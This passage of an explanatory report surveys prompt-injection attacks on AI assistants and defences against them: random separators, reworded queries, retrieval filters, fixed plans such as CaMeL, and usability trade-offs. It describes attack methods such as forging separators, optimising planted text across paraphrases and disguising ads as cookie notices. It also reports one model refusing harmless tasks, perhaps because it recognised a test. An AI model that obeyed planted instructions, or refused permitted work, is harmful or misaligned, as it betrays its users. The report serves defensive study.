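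But software companies already compete for standard queries such as "best accounting software for small businesses," so an assistant that rewrites an unusual request as one of these may move it out of a data void. The model may also answer from memory without searching, in which case a planted page cannot influence the answer. In one of Tannenbaum's tests, ChatGPT answered four questions ten times each without citing any source, and it named one established company in 30 of the 40 answers. Assistants' queries are probably easier to predict than people's, but that alone doesn't make them easier to exploit. Researchers could directly test how predictable the queries are by sending an assistant many wordings of the same request and counting the different queries it produces.

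### One answer instead of ten results

Someone who searches the web chooses among the results and can leave a site that looks wrong. An attacker whose page came second got about 17% of the clicks, and most visitors then ignored the offer. An assistant reads several pages and usually gives one answer, so the user may never see that the other pages disagree. Rivlin saw one highlighted number, and Germain found that Gemini did not say where it got its information.

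Appearing among the assistant's sources therefore seems to make a company much more likely to be mentioned. In Tannenbaum's larger dataset, when the sources included a company's own website but none of the queries named the company, GPT models mentioned it in 49% of answers and Gemini in 58%. When the website was not among the sources and no query named the company, the rates were 2.8% and 3.8%. Part of the gap could arise because some companies suit a question better than others, but it was still 40 to 49 percentage points when Tannenbaum compared repeated runs of the same request. These companies were real and gave little reason for distrust, and a mention is not always a recommendation.

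The assistant can also protect the user by comparing sources and rejecting a claim that a hurried person would accept, as the NPR test suggests. The risk is greater when an agent acts on what it finds, as the coding assistants did in the librepods experiment, because the attacker may not have to persuade anyone.

The comparison is also weaker for private collections such as a mailbox. Most subjects there have only a few documents, so data voids are common, and no search company looks for spam pages among them. But an outsider cannot search an employee's mailbox, as they could the web, to find out which subjects it covers badly.

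## Randomised prompts and reworded queries as defences

An attack that depends on predicting users' queries should fail if the designer makes those predictions wrong. Designers cannot change what people need to know, but they can vary what happens before and after a request. The table lists three options and the factor that each could lower in the earlier formula, P = C(k) × r × o.

| What the designer varies | Forecast it spoils | Factor it could lower |
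|---|---|---|
| The suggested prompts that users see | Which requests many people will click | C(k), the coverage |
| The hidden text that the product wraps around a request | How the product separates its own instructions from outside text | o, the chance that the model obeys |
| The query that the assistant sends to retrieval | The exact words that planted text has to match | r, the chance of retrieval |

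Varying the suggested prompts helps only if their subjects vary, because one planted text can match many wordings of the same question. Suggesting different subjects would spread clicks over more intents, much as limiting how many people can choose the same password would spread users over more passwords. Most research on variation as a defence concerns hidden text and search queries.

### Drawing the separators at random

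Products usually combine their own instructions with outside text in the same way every time. Suppose a product puts the outside text in curly brackets and tells the model to ignore any instructions inside them. An attacker who knows this can write a closing bracket, an instruction and an opening bracket, so that the instruction seems to come from the product.

*To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) proposes polymorphic prompt assembling, which changes the separators around outside text for every request. The software picks a pair of separators at random from a list to mark where the outside text begins and ends. It also picks a template for the product's instructions and writes the chosen separators into it, so that the model can locate the outside text. Developers can add this to an existing agent with two lines of code.

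The researchers started with 100 pairs of separators and tested them against variants of 20 strong attacks. They kept 20 pairs that failed less than 20% of the time, had a language model write variations on them, and repeated the process. This produced 84 pairs that each failed at most 10% of the time. Long rows of ordinary symbols with a label such as "BEGIN" worked best. Emoji never brought the failure rate below 10%, perhaps because the models treated them as decoration.

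In the main test, an agent had to summarise a text that contained an instruction to do something else. The researchers used 1,200 attacks of 12 known types and ran each five times per model. The attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time on GPT-3.5, 1.9% on GPT-4, 4.3% on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% on Llama 3.3. Some types succeeded much more often, such as attacks that asked the model to play a role, which worked 33% of the time on Llama. The defence added 0.06 milliseconds per request, compared with 30 to 500 for detectors that run a separate model.

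Wang and colleagues do not report how often the same attacks succeed without the defence, or with one good pair of separators used every time. The results therefore cannot show how much of the protection comes from randomness.

Their test of templates suggests that randomness can even do harm. With five templates on GPT-3.5, attacks succeeded between 21% and 95% of the time, depending on the wording. Choosing among the five at random would give an average of about 47%, more than twice the 21% from always using the best one. The main test used the best style of template, so it apparently varied only the separators.

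### How much the randomness adds

Wang and colleagues also calculate the odds for an attacker who has the whole list. Let n be the number of separator pairs, and b the average chance that an attack works even though it guesses the wrong pair. If a correct guess always works, the chance of success per attempt is

1/n + (n − 1)/n × b

With 100 pairs and b = 5%, the chance is 1% + 4.95% = 5.95%, and correct guesses contribute only the 1%. An endless list of equally good separators would lower the chance only to 5%. Measured in bits, as for passwords earlier, this would raise security from 4.1 to 4.3.

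*Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) replaces the fixed list with a new pair of separators for each request, computed from the time, a session number and a random number. Dorzhiev and Liu were mainly concerned about leaks, because an attacker who gets the model to reveal a separator from a fixed list can reuse it. Under both designs, the model revealed its separators every time it was asked outright, but the new ones were useless in later requests.

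The new separators also stopped more attacks, at least on one model. On Llama 3.3, a disguised and urgent-sounding instruction worked in 88 of 100 attempts against the fixed list and 38 of 100 against the new separators. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 45 and 38, a difference that could be due to chance. But the instruction was a fixed text that apparently included no guessed separator, so unpredictability is unlikely to explain the improvement on Llama, and the new separators may have been clearer markers.

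These results also show that an average over known attacks is a poor guide to any particular one. Splitting an instruction into pieces worked 1.6% of the time on Llama in the original study. Dorzhiev and Liu used a version of that attack on the same model, with the original list of separators, and it worked in 87% of 30 attempts.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tests attacks in which planted text imitates the punctuation of structured data, so that an agent misreads where one item ends and the next begins. Adding a random string to the field names in JSON, a common data format, cut the attacks' success rate from 31–43% to 3% or less, even when the attacker guessed the string. Secrecy mattered more on web pages, where attacks with a wrong guess always failed but those with a correct guess worked 60–100% of the time.

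Boundary markers can also work when attackers know them. *LTBD* (2026) trains small models to respect special markers around trusted and untrusted text. An attacker who knew the markers and forged them succeeded at most 0.48% of the time. But the training included the same five kinds of forgery as the test, so the result may not apply to new ones.

### Rewording the query before the search

Rewording the query is meant to defeat planted text written for one particular question. Chang and colleagues tested this by having a small language model write five paraphrases of each question and searching with those instead. Retrieval of their optimised text fell by less than 10% on most of the eleven collections and stayed above 90% on eight.

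The clear exception was a collection of papers on Covid-19, where retrieval fell to about 44%, roughly half its rate in the main tests. On MS MARCO, which the paper also lists as an exception, the rate was only slightly lower with paraphrasing (67.9%) than without it (69.8%).

Rewording achieves so little because a paraphrase keeps the meaning of the question, and the embedding represents meaning. Suppose the planted text has a similarity of 0.85 to the original question, and the paraphrase has a similarity of 0.95 to it. If the two differ from the original in unrelated ways, which is likely in a space with hundreds of dimensions, their similarity to each other is about

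0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

Legitimate documents also lose similarity when the query is reworded. One that scored 0.75 against the original query would score about 0.71 against the paraphrase, so the planted text would still rank above it. A rewording drastic enough to exclude the planted text would probably exclude many legitimate documents too.

The Covid-19 papers may have been an exception because the planted text probably outranked the fifth-best document only narrowly, so a small loss of similarity was enough to push it out of the top five. The attack had needed strings of ten word fragments to work for 88% of questions in that collection, and strings of five had worked for only 8%.

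An attacker who expects rewording can optimise the string for several paraphrases at once. Chang and colleagues averaged the embeddings of a set of paraphrases, made the string as similar as possible to that average, and tested it on a different set. This restored retrieval on every collection. On MS MARCO, retrieval reached 79.1%, higher than the original attack achieved without any defence. A string optimised for the average presumably captures what the paraphrases have in common.

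The paraphrases in this test may have been too mild to test the defence properly. In the published example, "Is it possible to open a US bank account" became a question about whether it would be feasible to establish one. But the agents' more drastic rewriting in the email tests rarely kept the optimised text out.

Random changes to the documents did no better. When the researchers masked ten random fragments in each planted document, it still reached the top five for every question in a finance collection. Masking the attacker's own ten fragments reduced retrieval, but a defender would first have to find them, and many were ordinary words such as "business".

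### Filtering what the search returns

A designer can also leave the query unchanged and reject suspicious results. Sung and colleagues tested a filter that rejects any document containing too many of the query's words, with rare words counting for more. When the limit was 95% of the query, the filter removed every planted document that repeated the whole query. That result was almost guaranteed, since those documents contain all of the query's words, so the filter's side effects and its performance against other attacks are more informative.

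The table shows results for an attacker who knows only four of the query's words. Ranking quality is a standard score from 0 to 1, measured without any attack.

| Filter rejects documents with | Exposure, SciFact | Exposure, NFCorpus | Ranking quality, SciFact | Ranking quality, NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 94% | 90% | 0.465 | 0.267 |
| 95% or more of the query | 78% | 22% | 0.440 | 0.134 |
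| 40% or more of the query | 5% | 0.3% | 0.082 | 0.065 |

The 95% limit did little damage on SciFact but halved ranking quality on NFCorpus. NFCorpus queries are so short that a good document is likely to contain all their usable words. The 40% limit stopped nearly all the planted documents but made the search almost useless on both collections.

Sung and colleagues also tried reranking for diversity, which lowers the score of any document resembling those already chosen. Exposure stayed at 100% on SciFact and 91% on NFCorpus. The method always picks the most relevant document first, which is often a planted copy of the query, and the attacker needs only one copy to be chosen. Reranking can push down the attacker's other copies, which may be why ranking quality improved slightly.

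A filter that weighs several signs can do less harm to search results. Zhou and colleagues designed one that combines relevance, signs of search manipulation and language that resembles an instruction. It made the large cut in exposure described earlier while lowering ranking quality by at most 0.002. Using the signs of manipulation alone gave similar exposure but lowered ranking quality by 0.11. The combined filter was less reliable against instructions worded as questions, and in one version of the search it missed half of the planted requests to judge a text's sentiment.

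Another experiment shows how easily an adaptive attacker can defeat a filter. Chang and colleagues used a language model to measure how improbable each document was. Their optimised texts averaged 154 and clean documents 47, so a filter could have told many of them apart. But when the researchers repeated the malicious text within the same document, the average fell to 14, because repetition is easy to predict.

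### Counting the retries

A random defence that stops 99 attempts in 100 sounds strong, but planted text gets many attempts. Suppose a product has 100 equally likely wrappers, meaning sets of hidden text around a request, and an attack beats exactly one of them. If the product draws a new wrapper each time, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Wang and colleagues calculate a 5.95% chance of success per attempt, which would give about a 71% chance of at least one success in 20 tries. That figure is less certain than the one in the 100-wrapper example, because a model's responses to the same text are not independent. Independence is a safe assumption there because the software makes a new random draw for every request.

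The 100 tries could be one assistant reading an email 100 times or 100 assistants each reading a web page once. An attacker who doesn't care which user falls victim can expect about one success per 100 readings.

The alternative is to choose a wrapper at random once for each installation and keep it. The table compares the two designs over 100 attempts against one installation.

| | One wrapper, drawn once and kept | New wrapper for each request |
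|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if the attacker repeats the same text | 1% | 63% |
| Chance of success if the attacker targets a different wrapper each time | 100% | 63% |
| Average tries needed when targeting a different wrapper each time | 50.5 | 100 |

Neither design is better in every case. A kept wrapper protects most installations from an attacker who plants one text and waits, whereas a new wrapper for each request gives that attacker a fresh chance every time. Against someone who can work through the whole list, drawing a new wrapper only doubles the average number of tries. (The last row assumes that the attacker keeps going until an attempt succeeds.)

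Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, make a similar case about machine learning in general. They argue that designers should avoid randomness where possible, and that it can make a deployed defence less secure than a fixed version. It also makes a defence harder to test. Dorzhiev and Liu recorded no successes in 30 attempts for several attacks, but an attack that works 9% of the time would fail all 30 attempts in about one of every 17 such tests.

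### The same problem with memory addresses

Operating systems randomised memory layouts to hinder attackers long before AI assistants existed. Some programming errors let an attacker make a program jump to a chosen address in memory. If every copy of the program keeps its functions at the same addresses, one attack works on all of them. Address-space randomisation moves the functions to a random position each time the program starts, so the attacker has to guess where they are.

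Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, attacked a web server protected in this way. On the 32-bit computers of the time, the system chose among 65,536 positions. The researchers guessed the address of a function that makes a program pause. A wrong guess crashed one of the server's processes, but the server replaced it with one that had the same layout. A correct guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds, which revealed the position of everything else in the library. In ten trials, the attack took 216 seconds on average and at most 810.

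Choosing a new position after every guess would have raised the average number of guesses only from about 32,768 to 65,536, which adds one bit of security. The table of wrappers shows the same doubling. Adding more positions helps far more. The researchers expected 64-bit computers to offer at least 40 bits of randomness, which would lengthen the attack from 216 seconds to about 115 years at the same guessing speed.

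By this standard, a list of 84 separators is tiny, at 6.4 bits. Dorzhiev and Liu use 96-bit separators, which nobody will guess. But the comparison with memory is limited, because a program that jumps to a wrong address almost always crashes, while a language model may follow planted text that has the wrong separator or none. Once the separators are long enough, the defence is limited by how often the model follows such text, and more randomness cannot change that.

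The developers of the memory defence suggested watching for crashes as a sign of guessing. Shacham and colleagues doubted this would work, because 216 seconds leaves an administrator too little time to respond, and shutting down the server automatically would let anyone take it offline. Assistants are even harder to monitor, since a failed injection usually causes no crash and may leave only an ordinary answer.

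### Attackers who know the defence

The best evidence that attackers can ignore separators comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defences. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers designed an attack for each defence and kept improving it. In one method, a language model proposed changes to the attack text, a program scored the results, and the best versions became the basis for the next round. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

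One of these defences, Spotlighting, uses delimiters to help the model tell trusted from untrusted text. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded against it about 1% of the time, and the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. A related defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. One successful attack on it presented the attacker's task as a step that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Such a text does not try to break out of the separators around it, so it would work in much the same way between any pair, although the researchers did not test polymorphic prompts.

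Defences that rely on a secret did no better. One, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a different request that the attacker is not supposed to know. If the agent takes the same actions both times, those actions probably came from the planted text and not from the user. The adaptive attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence. With full knowledge, the success rate rose to 95%, because the attack text included an instruction to ignore the malicious instructions if the agent's task was only to summarise.

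Other studies find a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the average success rate against a group of defences on one small model rose from 22% to 42% when the attacks could adapt. The attackers and tasks differ too much to compare the two sets of results directly, but in both, tests with fixed attacks overstated how well the defences worked. Wang and colleagues tested polymorphic prompts only with fixed attacks, so their results may also be overstated.

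### What a higher cost is worth

Defenders can fairly reply that a defence doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. They also concede that detectors can stop unsophisticated attacks, which may be most of the attacks an ordinary user faces.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% when the attacker was allowed the largest number of queries. A defence that makes each attempt slower or more expensive could therefore keep some attackers near the lower success rate seen with 150 queries.

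Random separators probably make an attack take slightly more work to prepare, because an attacker who tests it in advance has to run each version of the text several times. But this testing also tends to select texts that work with many separators, and the attacker can reuse such a text without repeating the tests.

Polymorphic prompts add 0.06 milliseconds per request, so they are still worth using as long as the separators and template are good. The danger is that a developer relies on them and gives an agent more access than it would otherwise have. The same applies to rewording queries, which may also change what the user meant.

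Checks outside the model have worked better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried for hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from nine protected configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary software that checked each answer before the user saw it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter is easier to build than most, because its designer knows exactly which secrets to look for. An unwanted email or purchase may look just like one the user asked for, so a filter on the agent's actions would also need access to the user's request.

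## Fixed menus, fixed plans and what variety costs users

The main security argument for making agents more predictable is that software that checks an agent's actions works best when the expected actions are known in advance. If an agent can do only a few known things, its designer can remove every permission it doesn't need, test each action before release, and treat anything else as a sign of attack. GitHub's triage template, described earlier, shows the benefit of removing unneeded permissions, because an attacker could make it do very little even though anyone can look up its routine.

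### Choosing from approved actions

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six designs, all meant to keep untrusted text from triggering a harmful action once an agent has read it. They doubt that an agent built for arbitrary tasks can meet this requirement with current models, so every design limits what the agent can do.

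The action-selector pattern is the most restrictive. The model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results, so they cannot influence it. In one of the paper's examples, a furniture shop's customer-service chatbot, the main danger is the customer's own message, because an attacker might trick a customer into pasting in a prompt that looks up their data and sends it out through a link. To prevent this, the shop lists requests that honest customers might make. Software compares the embedding of each message with the list and, if a listed request is similar enough, runs that request instead of the message. A malicious message may still match a listed request, but every request on the list should be safe to run.

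The shop has to predict what customers will ask, as an attacker does, because the chatbot refuses any request the shop didn't foresee. If the list covers 90% of requests, customers have to take the other 10% elsewhere. The pattern therefore suits assistants whose users mostly want the same few things, which are also the easiest assistants to attack by guessing. It is a poor fit for open-ended work such as sorting a user's files, where Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a fixed list of commands would lose most of the benefit of using a language model.

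### Fixing the plan before reading

The plan-then-execute pattern is less strict. The agent reads the user's request, commits to a list of steps, and only then opens anything an outsider could have written. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the agent plans to read today's calendar and then email the boss. Hidden instructions in a calendar invitation cannot add another step, such as opening a window.

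Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little from fixing its plan in advance, since the right steps rarely depend on what the emails say. The plan does need some flexibility. For example, telling a user's regular collaborators about a holiday means sending an unknown number of emails to people the assistant has yet to identify. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because it can no longer choose a different query after seeing a result.

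A short plan can be unsafe if the actions it allows are too broad. For example, an agent that has committed to using only the commands for finding and moving files could still move confidential files to a public network drive.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is a more elaborate system of this kind. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other has no tools and extracts what the program needs, such as an address, from untrusted text. Ordinary software runs the program and tags every value with its source and who may read it. Policies can check these tags before each action, for example to stop the agent from emailing a private document to an outsider.

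### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. They adapted the tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, so that one agent delegated work to several others. They switched off CaMeL's policies, so the results show what the fixed plan achieves by itself.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL |
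|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

(Claude Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised the test. On the 45 tasks that it didn't refuse, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with it.)

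The few attacks that still worked all relied on one agent copying untrusted text into its instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevented this by making agents pass such text separately. No attack then succeeded on any model, but GPT-5.5 completed only 66.0% of the tasks.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had to fix its plan before seeing any data and could not add a step that later proved necessary. GPT-5.5 lost tasks with no measured security benefit, since none of the attacks worked on it even without a fixed plan. This is weak evidence against fixed plans, because the attacks were not adaptive, and the researchers warn that stronger ones might succeed. A fixed plan prevents new actions even when an attack fools the model that reads the text.

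The policies reduced task completion much more. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of the 48 runs without the policies and 18 with them. Without them, only one of 240 attacks succeeded, so the policies had little left to stop in this test.

Garby and colleagues also built an agent whose planning model can decide in advance that a particular piece of untrusted data may be used in a sensitive step. With GPT-5.2 it completed 36 of 48 runs, and across three models only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Without this permission, the agent completed five or six fewer of its 48 runs with each of the other two models. Some tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, are impossible for an agent that may never act on untrusted data.

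Fixed plans are hardest to use when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, because each click depends on what appears. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out branches for everything that might appear. Of 109 tasks that an undefended Claude agent had completed, their version completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five. It used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) as an undefended agent. A variant that chose one step at a time, without letting the planner see the screen, used almost 30 times as many.

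### Noticing departures from routine

Known routines also make unusual actions easier to detect. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes software that learns rules from recorded runs of an agent and checks each proposed action against them. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, this reduced the attack success rate to 0.79% without reducing task completion. A simpler defence, repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, left the rate at 27.8%.

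The test replayed old recordings instead of running the agent live, so it cannot show what the agent would do after the software blocked an action, or how an attacker would respond to the rules. Still, the approach depends on regular behaviour. If an agent did the same job differently every day, the software would have to allow more kinds of action or interrupt more legitimate work.

### What a forecast is worth against a fixed plan

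Foerster and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the user's task and the agent's tools and can roughly predict the plan. The attacker still cannot add an action to the plan. In the earlier formula, C(k) and r can both be close to 1, but o is zero for any action outside the plan. This protection works even if the attacker has read the plan, whereas random separators are fully effective only if they stay secret.

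Accurately predicting a user's request still helps an attacker if the plan already contains something the attacker wants. Garby and colleagues examined the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking test and found that 97 of the attacks needed an action the plan would never include, such as a payment when the user had asked only for a summary of recent transactions. In the other 47 combinations, the planned steps could be enough for the attack to succeed.

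Against a fixed plan, an attacker therefore has to predict a request that leads the agent to the planted text and includes an action the attacker can use. Suppose planted text reaches the model in 10% of requests. If a third of those requests have a usable plan, which is roughly the proportion in the banking test, the attacker has a chance in only about 3% of all requests. The real proportion could be very different, because the test paired every task with every attack, however poorly they fitted. But common requests such as summaries usually need no payments or outgoing emails, so the requests easiest to predict may often be the least useful to an attacker.

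A plan can also be so broad that it hardly restricts anything. In one banking task, the user told the agent to follow the instructions in a file exactly. CaMeL's planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool. The plan was fixed, but the file's contents determined which branch ran, so an attacker who controlled the file could still decide what the agent did.

### What remains exposed

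A fixed plan does not guarantee that each step's contents are correct. In the calendar example, text in an invitation could change the email to the boss, for instance to ask for approval of something the user never mentioned. In a reply to an attacker, hidden instructions could make the assistant include confidential information in characters the user cannot see. Both attacks on the agent that Garby and colleagues built were of this type. The user asked the agent to make the payment requested in a file, and the attacker replaced the file's contents with a different payment request.

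False data is harder to block than false instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* reports that planted text disguised as trusted data, such as a sender's name, succeeded up to 50% of the time against leading defences for agents, compared with at most 0.7% for ordinary injected instructions. Most existing defences separate instructions from data, but not trusted data from untrusted data.

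False information can also make an agent choose the wrong branch of its plan, and predictability again helps the attacker. Almost every browsing task begins with a check for a cookie notice, so Foerster and colleagues wrote that check and other common routines into the planner's standing instructions. Together with a rule to verify the screen before each action, this raised success within three attempts from 18% to 58% on 60 tasks. It also made plans for the same task more alike, though their similarity was still only 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then showed that an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could send the agent to a website of the attacker's choice. The attacker needed to know only that the agent would look for a notice to close, not what the user wanted. Attacks on less routine steps, such as a transfer of funds, would require several false readings that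 fit the particular plan.

The software that enforces the plan may also have flaws. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL tags a value as secret if secret information causes the program to change it, but not if secret information causes the program to leave it unchanged. An unchanged value could therefore reveal that a customer's balance was above some amount, and the policies would let the agent send that value out. If many products used the same system, they would share such a flaw, although researchers would also have more reason to look for it.

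### Stable and changing menus

A designer could keep an agent's permitted actions fixed and still vary what users see, for example by rotating the suggested prompts. The best evidence on how this might inconvenience users comes from older software.

*A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (Findlater and McGrenere, 2004) tested three kinds of menu on 27 students. Each menu had a top section of four items. In one version these items never changed, in another the user chose them, and in the third the software kept replacing them with items the user had picked often or recently. The students made the same 200 selections twice with each menu, based on a real office worker's use of Microsoft Word. The researchers renamed the commands so that experience with Word would not help. The times below are from the second round.

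| Menu | Average time for 200 selections | Students who liked it best |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 306.5 seconds | 4 |
| User chooses the top items | 318.8 seconds | 15 |
| Software changes the top items | 331.6 seconds | 8 |

The self-changing menu was about 8% slower than the fixed one, or an eighth of a second per selection. Six students complained that its inconsistency was frustrating. But the fixed menu had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers knew which items the students would need most and put those at the top. The user-arranged menu in the first round is a fairer comparison, because its top section was still empty and it worked like an ordinary menu. Students took 410.7 seconds with it, compared with 354.2 with the self-changing menu.

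Change can therefore be worth the inconvenience to users if it brings the items they need closer. Rotating suggestions at random for security would inconvenience users without this benefit, unless they had nothing particular in mind.

The 22 students who properly arranged the menu themselves were as fast with it as with the ideal fixed menu, at about 301 seconds. Arranging it took an average of 142 seconds. Faster selections would save that much time after roughly 400 choices, or about eight weeks of the office worker's menu use. Four of the five students who didn't arrange it properly had used it before the other menus, which suggested that people need to see a good example before they arrange their own. A follow-up in *Comparing static, adaptable, and adaptive menus* (2004) found no significant effect of earlier experience, but was too small to rule one out.

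An assistant could similarly let users pin their own suggested prompts. Prompts would then differ from person to person, but nobody's would move without warning. This would make the exact wording harder for a stranger to guess, but it would do less to hide the subjects, since many people would probably pin a request for a summary of the day's email.

### Discovering what an assistant can do

Menu studies apply only partly to assistants. The students in them always knew which item they wanted and only had to find it. Someone using an assistant can type a request if the suggestion has moved, so moving it may disrupt them less. But they may not know what the assistant can do, and a fixed set of four suggestions would not show them most of its features.

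Shen and colleagues designed their suggestions for Adobe's marketing assistant to address this problem. Someone who asks how the software calculates a measure may not realise they can also ask how to monitor it, or what happens when it exceeds their contract's limit. The new suggestions drew on the conversation so far and on the kinds of question users tend to ask next. Ten people compared them with the old ones and judged them better at revealing features in 33.4% of cases, worse in 23.2%, and equally good in most of the rest. One of the engineers found the old suggestions more useful in half of the comparisons, so the same set may not suit everyone.

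These opinions about suggestions are not evidence that users discovered more. Both sets of suggestions also changed with the conversation, so the study cannot show whether varied suggestions work better than fixed ones, or whether either works better than none. A company could test this by giving some users the same suggestions every day, others a changing set and others none, then counting how many features each group uses a month later.

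### Support, training and testing

Visible variety also makes a product harder to explain. A help page can refer to a particular suggestion only if everyone sees it, and a trainer cannot easily lead a class through a task when each screen is different. Support staff need to know which version a user saw to reproduce a problem, so the product has to record it. Hidden variety, such as random separators, avoids these problems for users and trainers, but support staff still need the record.

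Both kinds of variety require more testing. Suppose a company offers 20 suggested prompts and wants to run each one 30 times against planted text. With one fixed set of hidden instructions, that takes 600 runs. With 84 pairs of separators, the number in the original polymorphic design, testing every combination takes 50,400 runs. The company could test a random sample instead, but might miss a pair that fails badly with one particular prompt. Recording the random choices lets the company reproduce a failure it has already found, but doesn't help it find others.

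Fixed plans can make testing easier, because software or a person can inspect a plan before it runs. This works best when the plan is short. For example, a user can quickly check a plan to read the calendar and email the boss. The plans that Foerster and colleagues used for operating a computer averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches. Few users could check such plans, so software would have to do most of the inspection.
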